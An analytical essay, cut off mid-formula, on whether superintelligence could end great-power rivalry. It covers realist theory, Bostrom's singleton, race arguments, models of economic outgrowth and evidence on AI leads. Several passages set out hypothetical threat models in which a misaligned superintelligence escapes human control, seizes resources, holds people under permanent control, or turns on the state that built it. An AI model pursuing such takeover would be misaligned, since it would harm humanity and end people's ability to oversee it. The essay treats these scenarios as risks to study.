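# Could superintelligence end great-power rivalry, and would the result be peace, tyranny or extinction?

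## What anarchy and hierarchy mean, and how superintelligence enters

Great-power rivalry is the contest for security and influence among the strongest states, those able to defend themselves against any other and to shape world politics. It produced the wars of eighteenth-century Europe and the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the main rivals today are the United States and China. Throughout, no authority above these states has had the power to make them keep the peace. Since the early 2000s some philosophers, and later some scholars of international relations, have asked whether superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could change that. Superintelligence might take control itself, enable one state to rule the others, give states a reason to unite, or leave the rivalry much as it was.

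### Anarchy, hierarchy and rivalry

Scholars of international relations call the absence of an enforcing authority above states "anarchy". The word does not mean chaos, since states trade, sign treaties and mostly keep them. Its opposite is hierarchy, in which one authority can give the others commands and enforce them. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz made this distinction the basis of his *Theory of International Politics* (1979) and of the school of thought called structural realism.

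A shopkeeper who finds a burglar can call the police, who can arrest the burglar, and a court can pass sentence whether or not the burglar agrees. A state under attack has no equivalent authority to call. The United Nations Charter of 1945 tells member states to refrain from the use of force, but when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it vetoed the Security Council resolution that deplored the invasion. Ukraine had to rely on its own army and whatever help other governments chose to send.

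Realists trace recurrent rivalry to this condition. Where nobody else will protect a state, it must look after itself, which Waltz called self-help. But if a government buys missiles purely for defence, its neighbour can't be sure of the purpose and arms too, leaving both poorer and no safer. This is the security dilemma, and it can start without an aggressor. States also respond to a rival's growing strength by building up their own forces or finding allies, and so tend to restore a balance of power. Waltz assumed only that states want at least to survive and at most to dominate everyone. On his account, the rivalry continues when leaders or ideologies change, and the defeat of one great power mostly makes room for another.

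Critics reasonably reply that rivalry varies even though anarchy is constant. India and Pakistan point missiles at each other, while Canada and the United States, under the same anarchy, do not. Alexander Wendt, in *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992), argued that the effects of anarchy depend on how states have learned to see one another. Waltz, however, claimed only to explain why war keeps recurring, not what causes particular wars. If Waltz is right, superintelligence could end great-power rivalry for good only by ending anarchy. If Wendt is right, states could stop being rivals without anyone ruling them.

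Waltz also did not equate hierarchy with peace. He pointed out that some of the worst bloodshed of the nineteenth century happened inside states, above all in China's Taiping Rebellion, which may have killed as many as 20 million people. He saw virtues in anarchy too, because states keep their autonomy and avoid the heavy cost of running a world organisation.

After the Soviet collapse, a number of scholars declared realism obsolete. Waltz responded in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* by asking what sorts of change would alter the international political system itself. In his theory, even a very destructive new weapon would not. Nuclear weapons made war between great powers far more dangerous, but they gave no state authority over the others. The claim is that superintelligence might change the system itself by letting someone acquire that authority.

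### From capable machines to a world ruler

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI well beyond that level, perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

An intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability that comes from AI improving AI, is the proposed route from anarchy to hierarchy. Systems that can do AI research help build systems that are better at it, and so on. This feedback could work through better software, better designs for specialised chips, and greater capacity to manufacture those chips. It matters to international politics because of its speed. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think a century's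 worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling AI and nobody agrees to slow down. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress. If superintelligence arrived slowly, other states would have time to adapt.

As of late 2026, there is no general agreement that any system is an AGI, let alone superintelligent, although a few writers maintain that AGI is already here. But AI does a growing share of AI research, and Rendall and colleagues say the crucial role of coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of the feedback loop.

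Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, supplied two further terms. The first, defined in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), is a decisive strategic advantage, which means a lead in technology and other resources large enough to make complete world domination possible. A state that could win any war, but only by losing its own cities, would not have such an advantage. A government that did have one might decline to use it.

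The other term, singleton, is older. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a friendly superintelligent machine whose plans nothing else could thwart would all qualify. Bostrom also included a self-enforcing moral code, whose followers favoured one another until refusing to follow it no longer had any advantage.

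The concept of a singleton is thus broader than that of a world government in the ordinary sense. A singleton could contain many different people and groups pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine singleton might enforce a few background rules and otherwise go almost unnoticed. The concept is also narrower in one respect, because a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as an arms race that every participant would prefer to avoid.

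Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to a historical trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations, which seems to lead towards a single unit. This trend is suggestive at best. Waltz could accept it up to the nation state but reply that it stalls there, because international organisations do not command great powers. Bostrom's other arguments do not depend on the trend. An agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could stop others from catching up. Support for a singleton might also grow gradually as coordination problems became more pressing, or quickly after a catastrophe, as support for the League of Nations and the United Nations did after the world wars.

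### Why a promise would not settle the matter

If one state seems about to gain such an advantage, it could promise not to exploit its position in return for the others leaving it alone. Under anarchy, this runs into the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later be able, and tempted, to break it. The political scientist James Fearon analysed this problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

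Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each state, so both would do better with any division that gives each more than 40. Now suppose both know that in a year one of them will have a 95 per cent chance of winning. War would then be worth 5 − 10 = −5 to the weaker state, so the stronger could demand the whole territory and get it. It may promise today not to, and may even mean it, but no court can enforce the promise. The declining state must compare 40 from fighting now with a fair share for one year and nothing afterwards. It may well choose preventive war, which is war to stop a rival from becoming stronger.

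A decisive strategic advantage is the extreme version of this shift, since the loser would forfeit far more than a territory. The difficulty also comes directly from anarchy, because states have no judge to enforce their agreements, whereas two companies in the same position could sign an enforceable contract. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help countries to bind themselves, in which case it would both worsen the problem and help to solve it.

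### The question enters international relations

For some years, mainly philosophers and AI researchers discussed world-ruling AI, while scholars of international politics wrote overwhelmingly about narrow AI, which works only in particular domains. One exception was Michael Horowitz, who raised the possibility in 2018 that a state with AGI could lock in its economic or military supremacy and bring international competition to an "end point". Another was Maurizio Tinnirello, who connected AI with global hegemony through offensive realism, the variant of realism in which states seek as much power as they can get.

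In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues used Waltz's distinction to describe two possible outcomes. A state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could "take international relations from anarchy to hierarchy". But if the superintelligence escaped human control, "it might itself become the hierarch". They consider any analysis that omits this second possibility drastically incomplete. Realists have always treated states as both the rivals and the would-be rulers, but a superintelligence that ruled would not be a state.

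Their practical target is the idea that the United States should race China to superintelligence. They see three risks in such a race:

- **Losing it.** At most one side can win, and nothing guarantees that the winner would be the side that started the race.
- **Provoking war.** A race would encourage governments to automate military decisions, perhaps nuclear ones, and leave less time to think in a crisis. Governments also cannot count AI capability as they count planes or missiles, so two sides could each go to war expecting to win.
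- **Losing control.** Developers in a hurry have less time for safety research, secrecy makes cooperation on it harder, and a single careless project could decide the outcome for everyone.

Past arms races carried the dangers of defeat and war. A race to build superintelligence adds a new danger, loss of control, which could arise if the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals other than those its makers or users intended. Rendall and colleagues treat misalignment as uncertain but too dangerous to ignore. If they are right, a state could finish first and still not control the system it built.

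They also doubt that the race is fully under way. They argue that China does not obviously talk or behave as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and that neither side has imposed secrecy or technology controls on the scale of the nuclear arms race. They qualify the claim about China with "at any rate in public". This is a large qualification, because a government with a serious programme would have strong reasons to hide it.

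### Routes and outcomes

So far there are four possible routes: a state conquers or coerces the rest, an AI seizes control, states unite by agreement, or the rivalry continues. The route alone doesn't determine whether the result is good. In the table below, "lasting peace" means that great powers no longer fight or prepare to fight one another and that people keep a real say in how they live. The second condition rules out a world tyranny, which would also have no great-power wars because it would have no rivals left.

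| Route | Lasting peace | Tyranny | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest or coercion by a state | The winner disarms its rivals, then shares power under rules that bind it too | The winner's leaders rule everyone, with no outside power to check them | The winner loses control of its own AI, or a war on the way kills everyone |
| Seizure by an AI | An AI with humane goals prevents war and leaves people largely free | An AI keeps people alive under permanent control | An AI takes resources that people need in order to live |
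| Agreed union | States create a limited common authority and keep it accountable | A faction captures the powers that states gave to the union | The union's joint project builds a misaligned AI |
| Continued rivalry | Deterrence, treaties or changed attitudes keep the peace without a ruler | Several governments use AI to make their dictatorships secure at home | Rivals fight with new weapons, or rush an unsafe AI into use |

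The twelve cells are not equally likely, and much of the disagreement is about which ones deserve serious weight. Someone who expects AI to do what its makers intend will worry mostly about who those makers are, while someone who doesn't expect this will think it matters much less which state wins.

A case can also begin in one row and end in another. Carayannis and Draper (2022), in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, distinguish war that a superintelligence enables from war that it directs. In an enabled war, a state uses the system to fight for global domination, and people choose the war and its aims. In a directed war, the system fights for global domination on its own behalf. The victims could face the same cyberattacks and drones in either case, but they could negotiate a surrender with an attacking government only in an enabled war.

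Draper had already noted that enabled war can turn into directed war in *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, an earlier version under his name alone. In the joint article, this happens when politicians take a system designed to benefit humanity in general and alter its goals to serve one nation. The hasty changes leave those goals inconsistent, and a system that has learned to value power and to treat outsiders as enemies may come to treat its owner as an obstacle too. Carayannis and Draper think the danger that the system will turn on its state grows once it has won that state global domination.

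This is a chain of conjectures about a machine nobody has built. The weakest step is the one from muddled goals to rebellion, since a system with inconsistent goals might as easily be useless as hostile. But the distinction does not depend on these conjectures. A government planning to rule the world through a superintelligence needs to know that the system will still obey once no rivals remain, and it would have to find this out before the war, when conditions would be quite different from those afterwards.

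## The view that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate the world

On this view, a state that built superintelligence before its rivals could turn a lead of months or years into lasting control over them. Some writers expect this control to come mainly from new weapons and others from economic growth, but nearly every version of the argument has the same six steps. Each step depends on a premise that a critic could reject.

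1. A state leads. One government, or a company whose work that government can direct, has AI that can do AI research before any rival has it. The premise is that somebody finishes clearly first and that the state controls the result.
2. The AI speeds up its own development. The premise is that the AI's growing ability outpaces the growing difficulty of the research.
3. The lead widens. The premise is that rivals cannot steal, copy or buy the advances as fast as the leader makes them.
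4. Research becomes weapons and output. The premise is that factories, raw materials and testing don't hold the new designs back for long.
5. The leader disarms, coerces or outgrows its rivals. The premise is that they have no weapon, nuclear missiles included, that would let them hold out.
6. The leader stops anyone else from catching up. The premise is that it can police AI development everywhere, that it chooses to, and that it still controls its own AI.

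Because the argument needs all six steps, moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who gave each step an 80 percent chance, once the earlier ones had happened, would put the whole sequence at about one in four. A one-in-four chance of ending up ruled by a rival is still too high for any government to ignore. The essay *Counter considerations on AI arms races* separates out a weaker claim, that it is possible to develop an AI technology that would give one of today's superpowers a decisive strategic advantage. One could accept this and still doubt that any state would develop such a technology far enough ahead of the others.

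### How a lead could widen

Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in *Superintelligence*. He treated the growth of a system's intelligence as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled design effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply nearly all of the effort. At a point Bostrom called the crossover, the system starts to supply most of it, and after that every gain in its ability adds to the effort that goes into the next gain.

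Bostrom illustrated this with a toy model. Suppose that human effort alone doubles a system's capability every 18 months. At the crossover, the system contributes as much effort as all the people do, and the next doubling takes only 7.5 months. Within 17.9 months of the crossover, capability has grown a thousandfold. The model rests on the strong assumption that recalcitrance keeps falling as the system improves. Bostrom had reasons to expect low recalcitrance around the human level, but he admitted that the shape of the curve was poorly understood and did not rule out a slow transition.

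The speed of the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence largely determines how many projects finish close together. If it takes days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second has begun the transition. If it takes decades, several projects will probably advance side by side. Bostrom also worked through an intermediate case in which two projects each need nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence, and one starts six months before the other. The leader reaches superintelligence in month 12, while the follower reaches the crossover only in month 15. So a six-month lead could be enough, even though the projects overlap for six months.

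Followers can normally narrow a lead by imitating the leader. Bostrom thought this might stop working once the gap was large, because the leader's discoveries might depend on equipment and knowledge that the follower lacked. If an AI did its own research, foreign intelligence services would have no disgruntled employees to bribe. The leader could also sabotage its competitors.

In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a LessWrong forum discussion of Bostrom's chapter, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability would bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Short of that, he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional. He also expected that if a firm grew economically dominant, others would confiscate its assets before it could turn its wealth into power. This is a good objection to the idea that a company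 could take over the world, but it is weaker for a state, which has an army to protect its assets.

### Why a state would want to dominate

Bostrom wrote about projects, which could belong to a company as easily as to a government. Applying the argument to great powers also requires an account of what states want, such as John Mearsheimer's offensive realism. Snyder explains in *Mearsheimer's World* that states in this theory pursue power to be more secure.

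Mearsheimer nevertheless thought that global hegemony was practically impossible, mainly because armies cannot easily cross oceans to conquer other great powers. He allowed one exception, a state with such complete nuclear superiority that it could devastate its rivals without fear of retaliation.

Tinnirello's *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system* (2018) applied offensive realism to AI. In the offensive-realist version of the argument, states seek global hegemony once technology makes it attainable. Great powers have settled for dominating their own regions because they could not do more, and superintelligence might remove that limit. Tinnirello noted many calls for AI to serve all of humanity, including Bostrom's principle that superintelligence should be developed only for everyone's benefit. If offensive realism is right, a government could sincerely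 endorse that principle and still race to build superintelligence, because it couldn't be sure that other governments would keep to it.

The theory explains why a state would seek hegemony, but it gives no reason to think that superintelligence would make hegemony attainable. Seeking hegemony also does not necessarily lead to war. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* starts from Mearsheimer's assumption and imagines a Hegemon and a Challenger both trying to build AGI, but concludes that aligned AGI would not greatly raise the probability of conflict. History offers some evidence on whether a state with a decisive advantage would use it, and the closest case is the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949.

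### Aschenbrenner and the Gulf War

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, presented this view to a policy audience in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He urged the United States to protect its lead over China, and his claims about the military effects of superintelligence are predictions, not evidence.

Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than any human counterpart, compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. In twentieth-century terms, an army would go from horses and trenches to modern tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years after that, and then to stealth and precision weapons. He also expects robots to automate physical labour, so the leading state could manufacture these weapons in enormous numbers.

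To show that a much smaller gap can be decisive, he turns to the Gulf War of 1991, as an example of what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery, if that. Attackers would normally want three to five times the defenders' numbers against such prepared positions. Aschenbrenner gives these figures for what followed:

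| | Coalition | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | 292 | 20,000 to 50,000 |
| Tanks lost | 31 | More than 3,000 |

The ground war lasted 100 hours. He credits the result to guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights, all of which Iraqi officers could have understood.

The comparison supports the claim that a technological gap of a few decades can make an army's size matter little on a battlefield. It is much weaker support for the claim that one state could dominate the world. More than five weeks of bombing preceded those 100 hours, and military analysts have disagreed about how much of the result was due to technology and how much to the coalition's better training. Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition also stopped after freeing Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years.

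Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence would overcome an enemy's nuclear weapons by finding hidden submarines and mobile launchers, sabotaging them with tiny drones, and building thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. This is the most contested part of his case, and the Gulf War provides no evidence about it. He thinks a lead of one to three years would be as decisive as the coalition's lead in that war. A lead of only months might be enough if the intelligence explosion were rapid, because the first superintelligences could perhaps shut down an enemy's forces by hacking before anyone had built a new factory.

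### The arithmetic of a lead

How much a lead is worth depends on how fast research is moving. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario, a century of progress happens in a decade, which is a tenfold speed-up. Suppose a rival is one year behind when the leader's research speeds up. Over the next twelve months the leader makes ten years of ordinary progress and the rival makes one, so the gap becomes 1 + 10 − 1 = 10 years. Then the rival's research speeds up too, and both advance at the same pace. The gap stays at ten years of ordinary progress, although the rival is still only twelve months behind on the calendar.

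More generally, the gap is the speed-up multiplied by the lead:

| Lead on the calendar | Research 10 times faster | Research 30 times faster | Research 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 7.5 years | 25 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 30 years | 100 years |
| 3 years | 30 years | 90 years | 300 years |

If research ran ten times faster than it does now, a state would need a lead of two or three years to produce a gap like the one in the Gulf War. A one-year lead would be enough if research ran 20 to 30 times faster, and a three-month lead if it ran roughly 100 times faster.

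Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, considered a similar range, from a three-year lead with technology advancing 10 times faster than usual to a 0.3-year lead with technology advancing 100 times faster. Both leads equal 30 years of ordinary progress. He argued that a state or project could gain a decisive advantage even if AI improved continuously across many projects, with no sudden leap by any of them. The argument fails if leaks also become ten or more times faster, because the lead would then shrink in calendar time as quickly as its value grew. How long AI leads last in practice is therefore as important as how fast research could go.

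The multiplication also leaves out manufacturing. A state with a one-year lead has ten years' worth of extra discoveries but only one year to build anything with them before its rival knows the same things. Aschenbrenner relies on robot factories, or on attacks that need no factories, to get around this.

The gap would not last for ever either. If research eventually reached a ceiling, the rival would reach it a year after the leader, and their technology would be equal again. To keep control permanently, the leader would have to use its temporary advantage to get something the rival could not later match. It could, for example, disarm the rival or claim resources that nobody else could then have.

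### Outgrowing everyone else

A state might also come to dominate without attacking anyone. Tom Davidson explored this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he called speculative and tentative. He left out military intervention by other countries to see whether a state could dominate through economic growth alone.

Fast growth alone is not enough for the first state to dominate. When economies grow exponentially, a rival that starts a year later with the same doubling time stays a year behind. If output doubles every year, the leader is twice the rival's size after one year and still twice its size after fifty. That ratio grows only if the rival cannot follow or if growth keeps accelerating.

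Suppose two economies start at equal size, but one begins to double every year while its rival cannot match its growth and doubles every 20 years. After seven years the leader has grown 128-fold and the rival by about 27 per cent, so the leader produces about 99 per cent of their joint output. If the rival then learned to double every year as well, it would remain about a hundredth of the leader's size.

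Accelerating growth, which Davidson calls superexponential, could widen the gap even if both countries had the same technology. He expects it once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, because a country could then spend its output on more labour, which would produce more output. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed growth up significantly. His illustration uses this equation:

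Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the size of the economy at the start, t is the time in years, and k sets the pace of growth. The larger economy has the larger Y₀, so its denominator approaches zero sooner. If two economies start at sizes 2 and 1, and k is 0.05, their ratio rises from 2 to 3 after five years, 11 after nine years, and about 100 shortly before year ten. In the equation, the larger economy becomes infinite at year ten. No real economy could do that, but the ratio could become overwhelming before physical limits slowed growth.

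Trade complicates this, because countries that trade with one another grow as a single bloc. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and if it did not trade, a bloc of all other countries would outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output. Davidson thinks AI could raise the American share above that level. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. (The ratio of American output to the rest of the world's is now one to three, and multiplying it by eight gives a share of about 73 per cent.) The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

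No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would hurt. The United States, for instance, would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that temporarily cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader that had produced more than half of world output would still do so, and at such growth rates it would soon recover. It might use the threat of a break to win a trade deal that preserved its lead.

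Davidson is least sure about copying. Followers can adopt technologies that the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Most of the world's workers and factories are also outside the United States. American AI companies would earn a great deal by telling German workers how to build robots in German factories, and those robots could then build more robots in Germany. To stop this, Washington would have to block sales its own companies wanted to make, which would slow American growth somewhat. Davidson thinks this would take a large, well-coordinated effort. He thinks the most likely candidate is an alliance that extends today's controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

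In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter argued that leaks would become rarer once AIs did the research, because no human would know the important secrets and spies would have nobody to recruit. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a large head start and nobody attacked it or imposed a severe embargo. The point about spies is plausible for the research itself, but buyers can still take apart the robots and chips that the leader sells abroad and learn from them.

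Davidson suggests that a country could make an economic lead permanent by taking resources in space. Only about a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90 per cent of world output that took 90 per cent of the solar system's resources would keep that share even after other countries had caught up in technology. He leaves open whether a country with only 60 per cent of output could take much more than 60 per cent of the resources.

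In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) built a formal model of a leader and a follower. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and the hardware that runs it. Better AI encourages wider use, experience from use improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Imitation by the follower narrows the gaps. In the model, if this feedback is stronger than the effect of imitation, even a temporary head start grows into lasting dominance.

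Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen parameters. The two economies converged in about a fifth of them. In 39 to 62 per cent, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, with the percentage depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded.

These percentages are shares of simulated cases, not probabilities. In 96 per cent of the cases with a hundredfold gap, the leader's technological advantage fed its own growth, as in an intelligence explosion. But Sytsma drew the parameter for this effect evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of all the simulations assumed a self-reinforcing advantage from the start. The other 4 per cent reached a hundredfold gap without an intelligence explosion, mostly because the leader reinvested its income in hardware. A shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, argues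 that rivals might build equally capable AI models and still fall behind in using them and in building infrastructure.

### From advantage to control

Sytsma distinguishes economic dominance from the power to coerce. A country with a hundredth of the leader's income might still refuse its orders, particularly if it had nuclear weapons. The leader would need some way to turn its advantage into control, and "domination" covers at least four such ways.

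Conquest is the most demanding route to dominance. The leading state must defeat its rival's forces, occupy the territory and replace the government. It must then run a hostile country, although robotic soldiers and police might make this far cheaper than past occupations.

Forced disarmament leaves the rival's government and laws in place but takes away its main weapons and its means of building superintelligence. Bostrom imagined a nation so far ahead that it could disarm all the others at the press of a button, without killing or injuring anyone. A disarmed country would have little defence against the winner's later demands.

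The leader could instead rely on threats. It would show what it could do, and other governments might comply if, for example, its drone swarms could reach every one of their officials. This would take few resources if it worked. But a rival that complies keeps its weapons and can wait for a chance to resist, so the leader has to keep the threat credible for as long as it wants obedience.

Lastly, the leader could buy consent. If it produced 99 per cent of two countries' combined output, it could roughly triple the other country's income by giving away 2 per cent of its own. It could offer medicines, cheap energy and a share of its wealth in return for a ban on rival AI projects. Many populations might accept this, though rulers who valued their independence might not. Bostrom also considered whether the leader could persuade other populations to disarm through an extremely effective propaganda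 campaign for global unity. That could look like consent while giving people much less choice.

In practice, a leading state would probably both pay countries that disarmed and threaten those that refused. A state that could buy its rivals' consent but not compel them would not have a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, though it might gain one if they sold it their weapons.

### Why dominance might bring peace

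The case for welcoming such dominance rests on the realist view that wars happen because of anarchy, the lack of any authority above states. A state strong enough to enforce peace would end that anarchy. The states under it would no longer need to arm against one another, and no rival could hope to defeat it in a war.

Aschenbrenner adds that superintelligence might make weapons of mass destruction cheap enough for small states and terrorists to get, and somebody would then have to prevent their spread. He thinks a treaty between equals is fanciful, because a country that cheated for a few months might gain a permanent advantage. He would rather have the United States and its allies build a lead of perhaps two years and use part of it to make their AI safe.

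In Aschenbrenner's account, the United States would offer China and its other adversaries a deal once it was clear that it would win the race to superintelligence. It would guarantee not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they accepted nonproliferation and safety rules. He expects them to agree because they would know they could not win. The deal would also spare the United States a desperate last attempt to sabotage its project. His precedent is the nuclear order, in which countries got help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for not building bombs, and American military power backed the arrangement.

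The offer's two parts, nonproliferation and non-interference, conflict. To enforce nonproliferation, the leader would need to inspect other countries' data centres and chip factories, and to act against any government that turned its inspectors away. Non-interference would therefore not cover the technology on which every other country's power had come to depend. The nuclear precedent is also weaker than it looks. The Soviet Union helped to draft the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its own arsenal under it, so the treaty was partly a bargain between rivals. Aschenbrenner's deal would leave only one side with superintelligence.

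The commitment problem applies here too, since no court could hold the winner to its guarantee. Aschenbrenner himself writes that it will be "difficult for anyone to resist the terrible temptation to use this power". He hopes the American constitutional tradition will restrain it, but the Chinese government would have little reason to rely on that for its survival.

Bostrom described a more generous settlement, in which the leader would use its temporary advantage to replace national rivalries and arms races with a fair, representative and effective world government. He doubted that there would be any cogent moral objection to this. Other states would have a say in the body that enforced the peace, so they would not have to rely only on the leader's promise. But the leader would have to give up its power to overrule everyone else at a time when nobody could force it to.

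## The view that no lead would be long or useful enough to end the rivalry

The six-step argument fails if any one of its steps is wrong, and most sceptics dispute three. They argue that rivals catch up within months, that AI may not speed up research enough for a lead that short to matter, and that new designs take years to become military power. If they are right, superintelligence might change the ranking of the great powers, but several would still face one another under anarchy.

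### How far ahead the leaders are

The best-measured lead is the one that closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, have over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 ECI points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months and 7 points, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a slight widening since October 2025. The lag is longer in hacking and related skills. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the top open-weight system in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored at the level the best closed models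 had reached six to seven months earlier.

These figures also give a rough idea of the gap between the United States and China, because the strongest closed models are American and most of the strongest open-weight ones are Chinese. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, the ECI gap has been between three and seven months since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The newsletter warns that such comparisons are incomplete, because the testers run every model in the same simple set-up, whereas developers train their models to work inside more elaborate coding tools.

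A follower that is four months behind also won't necessarily catch up in four months. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the analyst yaroslavvb (2026) used a different index and found that GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model already scored 60, and nobody could say how long an open-weight model would take to reach that score. The figures also exclude models that companies or governments have built but not released. A state that wanted a decisive advantage would presumably keep its best system secret, so the true lead could be much longer than the public one.

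Leads in earlier technology races were mostly longer than this, though not always. Bostrom compiled a table of such races in *Superintelligence*, and the cases below are among the best known:

| Achievement | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Thermonuclear test | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
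| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | Under 1 month |
| Missiles with several separately aimed warheads in service | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, about 1975 | About 5 years |

Some of these gaps depend on what counts as catching up. The Soviet device of 1953 used a weaker design than the American one, and the Soviet Union did not test a comparable bomb until November 1955, which would make the gap three years. The same is true of AI gaps, since a follower can match the leader's test scores without matching everything the leader's system can do.

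Espionage helped shorten the first of these leads. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American bomb project, gave Moscow the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect spying to make any AI advantage equally short-lived. A trained model is a computer file, so a thief who stole it would have the finished product, not just the plans. Rivals can also hire away staff, train their own systems on a leading model's answers, or learn from the leader's success that an approach works. OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model in September 2024 and kept the method secret, yet DeepSeek had a comparable model about four months later.

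The reply is that a stolen model immediately starts to fall out of date. A spy who smuggles out a copy every four months can keep a rival close behind at today's pace of research. But if the leader's research ran ten times faster, each copy would be more than three years behind, measured at today's pace, by the time the next one arrived. To keep up, the spies would need permanent access to the leader's network, and the rival would need enough chips to run what it had stolen. Theft therefore probably does keep leads short under present conditions, but its effect during an intelligence explosion would depend on whether the leader could block that continuous access.

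### What four months would buy

A four-month lead at ten times the normal speed of research is worth 40 months of ordinary progress. That matters far more in some fields than in others. In AI, 40 months separate GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, from GPT-5.6, released in July 2026. In submarines or fighter aircraft, 40 months of progress would mostly mean better electronics on the vessels and planes a country already had.

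The advantage would therefore be greatest where better software is itself a weapon. A state with 40 extra months of progress in finding security flaws could exploit the flaws immediately, and it could update the guidance software of every drone it owned. But for a four-month lead to match the technological gap in the Gulf War, research would have to run 60 to 90 times faster than normal, and the leader would still have only four months to build anything.

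The case that a short lead would not end the rivalry is therefore strong if research speeds up tenfold but much weaker if it speeds up a hundredfold.

### Whether research will speed up that much

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion, in which self-improving AI quickly becomes orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that the idea rests on growth assumptions that its defenders have not adequately supported. According to a forum summary of the paper, two of his main objections are that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and that a single bottleneck can stop the whole process, because no procedure runs faster than its slowest part.

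The evidence for the first objection is good. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity across the economy may halve about every 13 years. Over a century of progress, productivity would then halve almost eight times, so by the end each researcher would achieve about a two-hundredth of what a researcher achieves now. If progress is proportional to effort, progressing ten times faster than today at that point would require roughly 2,000 times as much research effort.

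No human workforce could grow that much in a decade, but AI might. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, a rate that would multiply it 2,000-fold in a little over six years. Sustaining that growth would take electricity and money that may not be available. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) leaves open whether AI research has already begun to slow down, or whether automation will first raise its productivity dramatically.

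The bottleneck objection is more precise than it looks, because one can calculate how tight the bottleneck is. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) considers a research team with unlimited computing power in which AI can do a share α of the tasks and people must do the rest. The team's research capacity can never exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

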